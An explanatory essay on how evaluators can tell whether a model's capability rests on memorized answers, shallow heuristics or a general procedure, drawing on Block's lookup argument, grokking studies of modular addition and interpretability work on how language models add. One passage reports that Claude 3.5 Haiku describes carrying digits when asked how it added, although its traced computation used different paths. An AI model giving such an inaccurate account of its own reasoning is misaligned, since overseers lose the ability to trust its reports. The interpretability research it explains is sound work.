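# Memorized answers, shallow heuristics or a general procedure: how to tell what lies behind a deployed AI model's capability

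## Three ways to get a right answer, and why a test score cannot separate them

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, computer code or, with access to other software, actions. Its inner workings form during training and are not designed by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand them. People therefore find out what a model can do mostly by testing it. An evaluator gives the model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and reports the share it gets right.

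That share does not show how the model arrived at its answers. It may have used *lookup*, which many researchers call memorization, and retrieved a stored answer to the same question or a near copy of it. It may have applied a *shallow heuristic*, a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs because it relies on a regularity that does not hold for all inputs. Or it may have carried out a *general procedure*, a method that gives the right answer across the whole class of inputs, including those unlike anything in training. To predict how the model will do on questions outside the benchmark, we need to know which of these it used.

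### Three adding machines

Suppose three machines add pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. The lookup machine holds a table of all 10,000 sums and reads off the right entry. The no-carry machine adds the units and writes down only the last digit, then adds the tens and writes down the full result, without carrying a ten from the units column. The carrying machine uses the method schools teach.

The no-carry machine is right whenever the two units digits sum to 9 or less. If the first digit is 0, all ten values of the second qualify; if it is 1, nine do; and so on down to one value when it is 9. That makes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 of the 100 pairs, so the machine is right on 55% of questions. On the other 45%, its answer is ten too low.

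On a test made up of sums that need no carrying, all three machines score 100%. Two further questions tell them apart.

| Question | Lookup machine | No-carry machine | Carrying machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 35 (on the test) | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 27 + 35 (needs a carry) | 62 | 52, wrong | 62 |
| 312 + 425 (three digits, no carry) | no entry | 737 | 737 |

The no-carry machine gets 27 + 35 wrong, and the lookup machine gets 312 + 425 wrong. Each gets the other sum right. More questions of the original kind would expose neither machine. Random two-digit questions would soon expose the no-carry machine, which has about a 1 in 400 chance of getting ten in a row right, but they would never expose the lookup machine, because its table covers them all. A machine that had stored only the hundred sums on a published test would be much easier to expose, because it would fail on almost any new two-digit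 sum.

The three categories have no sharp boundaries between them. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) describes a short instruction book for adding, with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and rules for combining the columns. He notes that a 100 × 100 table would work equally well, because it treats each pair of digits as one digit in base 100. The lookup machine uses this same table, and adding rules for combining columns makes its 10,000 entries part of a general procedure. Levesque judges whether a method counts as addition by how easily it extends to longer numbers and longer lists.

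One network can also memorize and compute at once. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small network on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers after replacing 5% of the answers with random wrong ones. Judged by the first digit of each answer, the trained network reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still gave correct answers to sums it had never seen. The researchers then read the network's intermediate values on the sums with wrong answers. Partway through, those values pointed to the correct digit about half the time; one layer later, the memorized digit had replaced it in nearly every case. So the network was still computing the real sum before it gave the memorized answer. The researchers also concluded that it spread each memorized answer over many parts of the input and the intermediate results, unlike a table with one entry per question. It is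 therefore safer to use "lookup" to describe what a model does than to describe how its weights store information.

Evidence from larger models points the same way. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked components of language models' weights by how sharply the training error responds to changes in them, then removed the components that this ranking ties to memorization. The models got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but logical reasoning and answering factual questions from a supplied text held up. Arithmetic apparently relies on narrow, specialized structures, even though it looks like a textbook case of procedure; a later section traces how language models add. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recommend asking which mechanisms perform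 a given task inside a given model, instead of trying to place language models as a class somewhere on the scale.

### Block's conversation machine and the reply from size

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument that behavior alone cannot settle such questions. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it continues this way for the hour.

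Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had come up with every clever reply. He concluded that being able to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block himself raised the objection that no such table could exist. By his rough count, if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, the table needs 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

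Physical possibility matters much more to people who test real machines. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) generously capped the information the universe can hold at 10<sup>200</sup> bits. Spoken English carries roughly five bits a word, so about 140 words of open conversation, less than a minute of speech, allow more possibilities than any physical table could cover. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also accounted for the time signals need to travel from distant parts of the store, which lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius, at a density of a terabit per cubic centimeter, the limit is under six seconds.

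McDermott (2013) raises a different objection in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. A computer could in principle generate the whole table automatically from a working model of a mind. The table would then be a transformed version of an intelligent program, and it is no longer obvious that it would lack the program's intelligence. This objection matters for deciding what to call intelligent, but it does not help an evaluator predict performance, because even a table made this way has no entries past the end of the hour.

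The argument that a lookup table would be too large to build does little to protect an ordinary benchmark, because it depends on the test being open-ended. In Levesque's example, a table of the sums of any twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries and cannot exist. A table for two ten-digit numbers needs 10<sup>20</sup>, which he put at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009, and the lookup machine's 10,000 sums fit on any device. A table for a benchmark with a thousand published questions needs only a thousand entries. In Shieber's more general version, the storage needed for a fixed sample of questions grows only in proportion to the sample, while the storage needed for a fixed fraction of all possible questions grows exponentially with their length. Impossibility arguments therefore rule out lookup when the questions are fresh draws from a very large space,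 but not when they come from a fixed list that may have been in the training data.

They also don't rule out shallow heuristics, which take up hardly any room. Block cites Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and replying with a stock phrase. It fooled people remarkably well in short conversations. Block suggested that a hybrid of a modest table and a set of such tricks might do as well in a Turing test as most people would. That hybrid is the more realistic worry for narrow tests.

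### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct way to find out more is to change the questions. An *out-of-distribution probe* tests a model on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a known way, as 312 + 425 differs from every entry in the two-digit table. A large drop in the score suggests that the model relied on lookup or on a heuristic that fails on the new inputs. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes an unusually exact version that uses strings from a known grammar. A model that has learned nothing scores 0 bits, and one that knows the grammar completely scores −14.51. If scores on familiar and held-out strings fall together toward that figure, the model is generalizing. If the score on familiar strings falls below it while the score on held-out strings stays higher, the extra drop must come from memorizing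 particular strings, because there is nothing more to learn about the grammar. Real benchmarks have no such reference point. A drop on altered questions may just mean that the new questions are harder, and a model that does well after one change may fail after the next.

Contamination analysis looks at the training data instead. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in that data. In *soft contamination*, the data contains items with the same meaning as test items but different wording, which a search for matching text can miss. If the training data is open, an evaluator can search it. For closed models, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes an indirect method, in which the evaluator hides one answer option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models reconstructed missing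 options from MMLU, a widely used exam covering many academic subjects, far more often than chance would predict. That is good evidence that the models were exposed to the test, but it does not show that they rely on that exposure to answer. The carrying machine would still add correctly if its designers had shown it every sum on the test. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several measures of memorization on the same strings and found that even the point at which a model has memorized a text depends on the measure used.

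When a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions such as running commands and opening files, an evaluator can read its *execution trace*, the ordered record of its actions and of what it observed after each. Block gives an example of how such a record helps, in which a human player, Jones, plays two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both by repeating each one's moves against the other. The moves of either game alone show only fine chess, but an ordered record of everything Jones did at both boards reveals the copying. Similarly, a trace can show that an agent found a solution by trial and correction, or that it opened a file containing the answer. It cannot show what the network computed between two actions, so if an agent writes the correct program at the first attempt, the trace is compatible with either recall or skill.

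Circuit evidence comes from inside the network. A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular computation. Sharkey and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability, the field that gathers this evidence, as having three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. A component that is active during addition may play no part in producing the answer, so researchers intervene to test whether it does.

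In *ablation*, researchers switch off part of the network and see what stops working. If an engineer removes the carry from the carrying machine, it becomes the no-carry machine, and its score on random questions falls from 100% to 55%. In *activation patching*, researchers replace an internal value with the value from another input to see whether the output depends on it. The lookup machine has no carry signal to copy, but the carrying machine does. It normally answers 56 to 21 + 35, which needs no carry. If the engineer copies in the carry signal from 27 + 35, it answers 66. The error of exactly 10 confirms that the signal adds 1 to the tens digit.

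*Faithfulness* is the share of the full model's behavior that a proposed circuit reproduces on its own. It depends on which inputs researchers test. Suppose someone proposes that the carrying machine consists only of two column adders. That circuit is 100% faithful on sums without carrying but 55% faithful on random pairs, because it leaves out the carry. Researchers who check a circuit only on benchmark questions can therefore miss parts of the mechanism that those questions don't use.

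Du and colleagues used these tools on a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The network had to find the mentor, Drew, before it could find Drew's crush. For questions with memorized wrong answers, it could in principle have skipped this step. The researchers erased the signal for the intermediate person from one layer's values and put the altered values back. This made the memorized answers less likely, though it did less damage than on new questions that the network had to reason through. Changing the question could not have revealed this dependence. However, the network was tiny, and Sharkey and colleagues say that the field is still far from meeting most of its goals.

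### Dangerous capabilities and the two directions of error

These distinctions matter most when the skill being tested is harmful. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or assisting work on a pathogen. Developers use the result to decide on release and safeguards. A *false alarm* indicates an ability that the model lacks outside the test, and can hold back a harmless model. A *false reassurance* misses an ability that the model has, and can lead developers to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

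Lookup and heuristics are best known for causing false alarms, but they can also cause false reassurance. If adding were the dangerous skill, the no-carry machine would raise a false alarm on a test without carrying. On a test where every sum needs a carry, it would score zero, and an evaluator might report that it cannot add, although it is right on more than half of all two-digit pairs. Someone who dismisses a score because the test questions were in the training data takes a similar risk, since the model may also be able to solve them. Lookup can also be dangerous in itself if the stored answer is the one an attacker needs.

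Larger tests reduce only some of these errors. Shieber's 2007 paper gives an example in which a machine has a general ability if it answers more than half of all possible questions correctly, and passes the test if it answers more than three quarters of a random sample correctly. The chance of passing a machine that lacks the ability is then below e<sup>−k/16</sup> for k questions, or about 1 in 500 for a hundred questions. The chance of wrongly failing a machine also shrinks exponentially if its true accuracy is comfortably above the pass mark. The no-carry machine, at 55%, would count as able to add by this definition, so the threshold needs as much care as the number of questions. The evaluator must also draw questions at random from everything the ability is supposed to cover for the calculation to hold, because the no-carry machine would still get full marks on a thousand sums without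 carrying.

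## A small network that moved from a table to an algorithm

The case that researchers understand best involves a network far smaller than any deployed model. Its task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. This task, called addition modulo 113, has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of them and held out the rest. The network is a one-layer transformer, a single block of the architecture behind large language models. Its attention layer combines information from the two numbers and passes the result to 512 artificial neurons, whose outputs determine a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

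The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the held-out ones, as a machine with a stored table would. The researchers kept training it on the same questions, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its held-out accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump in *Grokking* (2022) and named it *grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it came to light because a researcher went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

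### How the trained network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the final network's method from its weights. It places the numbers around a circle and adds angles.

First, the network converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The angle w is k × 360°/113, where the whole number k is the frequency. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns and leaves the point where it was, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 share a point. The conversion is a lookup, but the table needs only one row for each of the 113 numbers. Levesque's instruction book for adding also contains a small table inside a general procedure.

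Second, the network finds the point for a + b from the points for a and b. Two identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Each term is the product of a value that depends on a and a value that depends on b. The attention layer and the neurons approximate these products.

Third, the network scores every candidate answer c, using another identity:

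cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is 0 or another multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer.

An ordinary clock face shows the steps with easier numbers. The modulus is 12, and for k = 1 the angle w is 30°. To add 8 and 7, place 8 at 240° (cosine −1/2, sine −√3/2) and 7 at 210° (cosine −√3/2, sine −1/2). The identities then give:

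cosine of the sum = (−1/2)(−√3/2) − (−√3/2)(−1/2) = 0

sine of the sum = (−√3/2)(−√3/2) + (−1/2)(−1/2) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which matches the remainder when 15 is divided by 12. The score of candidate c is now sin(30°c), which is 1 for c = 3 but also 0.87 for its neighbors 2 and 4. A little noise could therefore give a wrong candidate the highest score. Repeating the calculation at a second frequency and adding the scores helps prevent this.

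| Candidate | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead over the runner-up grows from 0.13 to 1. The real network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14 alone, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990.

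Wave patterns in the weights might have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also removed parts of the network's computation and measured the effect. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the proposed circuit does better than the whole network. The researchers could check this on every possible question. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' combined activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that the output weights use. Without those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

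### What was happening before the jump

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in saved versions of the network, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the output scores keep only the waves for a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if the algorithm works. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them barely affects a memorized table, which is spread over all frequencies, but it disables the algorithm, which depends on them.

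| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network's ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and held-out questions. But excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was coming to depend on the algorithm even for questions it had already memorized.

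Held-out accuracy hardly moved at first because the network added the contributions of both mechanisms together. On a new question, the partly formed algorithm favored the right answer, but the remains of the memorized solution added noise to the scores. When the researchers filtered out everything but the key frequencies, accuracy on new questions improved earlier than it did in the unfiltered network. Shortly before the jump, an ordinary test on new questions would have suggested that the network could not add, although most of the algorithm was in place, and such a result would be falsely reassuring if the skill were dangerous.

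The network seems to switch because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's weights unless they help reduce the loss. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a memorized solution needs more weight for every extra training question, while the algorithm needs the same amount however many there are. Their other experiments fit this explanation. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never switched, and their excluded loss did not rise either. Networks generalized right away when the training set contained 60% or more of the questions, but with 10% or 20% they had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

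The delay appears only under a narrow range of conditions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which uses addition modulo 97, limits training to 20% of the pairs because larger shares remove the delay. In a related test on five-digit sums, Nanda and colleagues gave a network fresh random questions at every step, and its training and held-out losses fell together. The gap returned when they restricted training to 700 sums. These results tie the long delay to repeated training on a small set, though people sometimes cite grokking as a reason to expect sudden jumps in ability.

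### Two procedures with the same score

We can know that a network follows a general procedure without knowing which one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called the method described above the *Clock* algorithm and found that some networks use a different one, *Pizza*. The *Pizza* algorithm appeared when they held the attention layer fixed so that it could no longer multiply values from the two inputs.

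A Pizza network starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 7 lies in the direction 225°. The midpoint between 11 and 4, which also add up to 15, lies across the center, at 45°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the center, and these lines divide the disk into slices. Doubling either 225° or 45° gives 90°, which is 3 o'clock again. The network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and its neurons can easily compute absolute values.

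The resulting score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and it makes the method fail when they lie opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the correct answers are 0 and 2. For both pairs, every candidate answer scores zero, so the scores don't identify the correct one. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce weak scores.

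Both networks reached 100% accuracy because they combine several circles, and a pair of inputs that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues exposed the Pizza network's weakness by removing circles. With one circle left, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly and failed completely at certain distances between the inputs. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100%. The Pizza network's full output scores also vary much more with the distance between the inputs than the Clock network's do. An evaluator could detect this difference from the scores without examining the network's internals, but not from the final answers alone.

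Many networks used neither method in a recognizable form. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in the study arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. The study left most of the other solutions unexplained.

Later papers dispute how deeply Clock and Pizza differ. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which each neuron responds to a group of numbers that behave similarly at its frequency, and the output layer finds the answer on which the groups agree. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise treats them as two routes through the same geometric map. These accounts are compatible with what Zhong and colleagues measured, since two programs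 can share a strategy and differ in their steps. But an evaluator needs to know the steps to predict errors. The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| can be used to predict which questions a damaged Pizza network will get wrong first, while the shared strategy can't.

McCracken and colleagues also report that one team had extended the angle-adding explanation to networks trained on a related task, combining permutations (reorderings of a list). A second team analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. So even with tiny networks and full access to their weights, researchers can settle on an explanation that others later overturn.

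### Memorized answers that build on the procedure

Nanda's account suggests two separate mechanisms, a table and an algorithm, that compete until the table disappears. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found a network in which the two were in largely separate neurons. They trained networks on modular addition with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, a network could memorize the wrong answers and still answer nearly all held-out questions correctly. Some of its neurons had the regular wave patterns of the algorithm and others did not. When the researchers deleted the irregular neurons first, the network lost the memorized wrong answers but still did well on new questions. When they deleted the regular ones first, it kept the memorized answers but did badly on new questions. With enough weight decay, the network gave the true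 sums even for the training questions with wrong answers, so it scored only about 65% on its training set, while scoring 100% on held-out questions.

Du and colleagues, whose network computed the real sum before giving a memorized wrong one, found much more overlap. They traced the circuits for both behaviors, and the circuit for correct addition lay largely inside the one for memorized errors. Their network also learned in the reverse order. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct first digit on nearly all the questions with wrong training answers, even though it had never seen the correct answers to them. It began to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

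In single neurons, memorization appeared as small exceptions to existing patterns. The network had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of the correct 7564. One influential neuron normally responds strongly to sums in a range that includes 7564. After memorization it kept that pattern almost everywhere, but on this question its activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neuron activity from before memorization, the network largely lost its memorized answers and still added new numbers correctly. When they instead supplied the correct first digit for a sum it had memorized wrongly, the network usually completed the rest correctly.

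The two studies differ in architecture, task and share of wrong answers, and any of these differences might explain why the mechanisms were separate in one and overlapped in the other. Lookup and procedure can therefore share parts of a network. When they do, memorization is harder to remove safely, because cutting out shared components may damage the general skill. Du and colleagues worked mainly with small networks trained from scratch, but a half-billion-parameter model they trained on the same sums also computed the correct digit first and the memorized one later.

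### What carries over to large models

The modular-addition work shows that a network trained only on examples can acquire a general procedure, and that its mechanism can change while its training score stays at 100%. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar result in a different architecture, an image-generating model that learns modular addition from pictures of numbers, also after a delay and with the same trigonometric identities. The next section examines the claim that large language models use a version of the Clock when they add.

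The researchers could be certain of this result because of conditions that deployed models rarely meet. They chose the training questions, so they knew exactly which other questions were new to the network. They could also test every possible input, so they didn't have to guess how the network would behave on untested ones. A language model's training set is usually secret and too large to inspect fully, and nobody can list all the requests it might receive. The task also had a known mathematical structure, so the researchers knew what to look for, but there is no comparable formula for writing a working exploit or planning a laboratory procedure.

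Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a task that needs a single circuit, while larger models use more and bigger circuits for harder tasks. Computing restricted and excluded loss also requires knowing the key frequencies, which differ between training runs and which the researchers read off the finished network. Even with those measures, they could not predict when the jump would happen.

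## How language models add numbers

Large language models learn to add from general text, along with thousands of other skills, so there is little reason to expect an algorithm as tidy as the one Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. Three teams have traced how these large models add. One describes a bag of heuristics, another describes a version of the Clock, and the third describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that looks up its last digit.

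All three worked mainly with short sums. Language models process text in chunks called *tokens*, and many models treat any number up to several hundred as one token. Such a model computes the whole answer to 36 + 59 inside the network in a single step, without writing any working.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four openly available models, mainly Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used questions such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations.

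They located the circuit by activation patching, copying values from an unrelated question such as "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =" and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. Very few attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that copy information from one position in the text to another, made much difference, and six were enough for addition. These heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer.

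To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the arithmetic questions and checked how strongly the model still favored the right answer. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly, so we can't tell from this result whether the same circuit explains its mistakes.

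In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 in total for each operation, were enough for the model to answer correctly. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and often found a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others are active when a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, when the tens digit of the result is 5, or when the two numbers are the same.

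Rules like these can pick out an answer together, although none of them can do it alone. In the model, each rule adds a little to the scores of all the answers it fits, without eliminating the others, and the right answer normally ends up with the highest total. For 226 − 68, the range rule fits 31 candidates. A rule for results that end in 8 would fit only three of these (158, 168 and 178), and of those three, a rule for results with 5 in the tens place would fit only 158.

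An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It counted a neuron as a match if the heuristic's rule covered at least 60% of the questions on which the neuron contributed most. Nikankin and colleagues drew up the list of types themselves after looking at the patterns, and they acknowledge that a list made by people may miss the categories the model uses.

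Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules matter. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one rule and compared 100 questions that the rule covers with 100 that it does not. Accuracy on the covered questions fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on the others. It did not fall to zero because several rules support each answer and some neurons fail to respond to questions that their rule should cover. In the other experiment, for each question, the researchers switched off neurons from several rules that apply to it. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model built for research, switching off 25 neurons per layer from applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

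The team also compared 50 questions that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more rules applied to the wrong ones, but together they boosted the correct answer slightly less. So the model seems to fail because the combined effect of its rules favors the correct answer too weakly, and seldom because a rule is missing. Saved versions of Pythia showed the rules accumulating gradually during training. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, as the algorithm replaced the table in the modular-addition network.

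### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J (an older open model with six billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The internal values for a number a turned out to fit the formula

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

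The bracket holds nine values: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods. The matrix C, fitted to the data, converts them into the thousands of values the model uses. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, as in the Clock. The term a stretches the circles along a line, so that the numbers wind around it like steps on a spiral staircase.

On this account, the model adds by rotating, which gives the following angles for 36 + 59.

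| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, give or take |

Neighboring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but parity and the last digit each rule out both of those answers. The method needs no separate carrying step because the rotation on the largest circle already takes the tens digit to 9.

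To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal values for that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They compared the helix with the model's real values and with principal component analysis (PCA), a general-purpose statistical summary that also used nine components.

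| Task | Real values | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real values, and more than the summary does. Removing the helix from the model's values hurt addition about as much as removing all information about the number at that layer. But the helix does worse than the summary on rounded division, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, so the model probably also represents numbers in ways the formula leaves out.

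Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the sum through GPT-J's layers, which they number from 0 to 27. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not find the multiplication of cosines and sines that the Clock would use to combine the two helices, so they infer the rotation from its inputs and result, which they showed are present in the model.

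Their study of GPT-J's errors shows the risk of guessing a mechanism from mistakes. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. When it gave a wrong number, that number was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. The researchers traced the errors to the final layers, where the scores rise and fall with a period of ten, so answers ten away from the right one also score highly. A general bias toward smaller numbers makes "ten too low" the more common mistake. The no-carry machine is also ten too low whenever it is wrong. If GPT-J were failing to carry too, its answers that are ten too low should come mostly from sums that need a carry, but a statistical test found no such link.

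### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement model that approximates the neurons with 30 million *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing. They traced which features influence which on a given question, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check what they had traced. They estimate that this method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the questions they try, and the examples they published are successes.

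"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that the model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feeding a feature for a sum near 92. The other looks up the last digits in a memorized table of one-digit sums, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95, a number near 92 that ends in 5.

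The same lookup feature, for 6 + 9, is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical observations, in which a measurement begins at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" would not explain why the model uses the same component to date a journal.

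When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace of its computation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's account of how it found an answer is therefore weak evidence about its method.

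### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement may come from describing one mechanism at different scales. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 5 is most active for numbers that have the same remainder when divided by 5, while one that responds to the circle with period 100 is active over a broad range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would classify the first as a remainder heuristic and the second as a range heuristic. In Claude, the last-digit path serves the same function as the circle with period 10, and the size path serves that of the largest circle and the straight line.

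Some of the disagreement is factual. Nikankin and colleagues say that wave patterns are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum explains less in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J. They also note that the Llama neurons in the heuristics study look different from the ones they found, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, neither of which adds reliably. Nikankin and colleagues treat imperfect accuracy as a reason to deny that a model has an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method an algorithm because they can describe its steps in order, and they look for the source of the errors in one of those steps. Neither study could show that the method is a general procedure, because both tested only numbers that fit in one token. The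 helix does not look promising by Levesque's standard, which is how easily a method extends to longer numbers. The helix's longest period is 100, and GPT-J's representation changes abruptly between 99 and 100.

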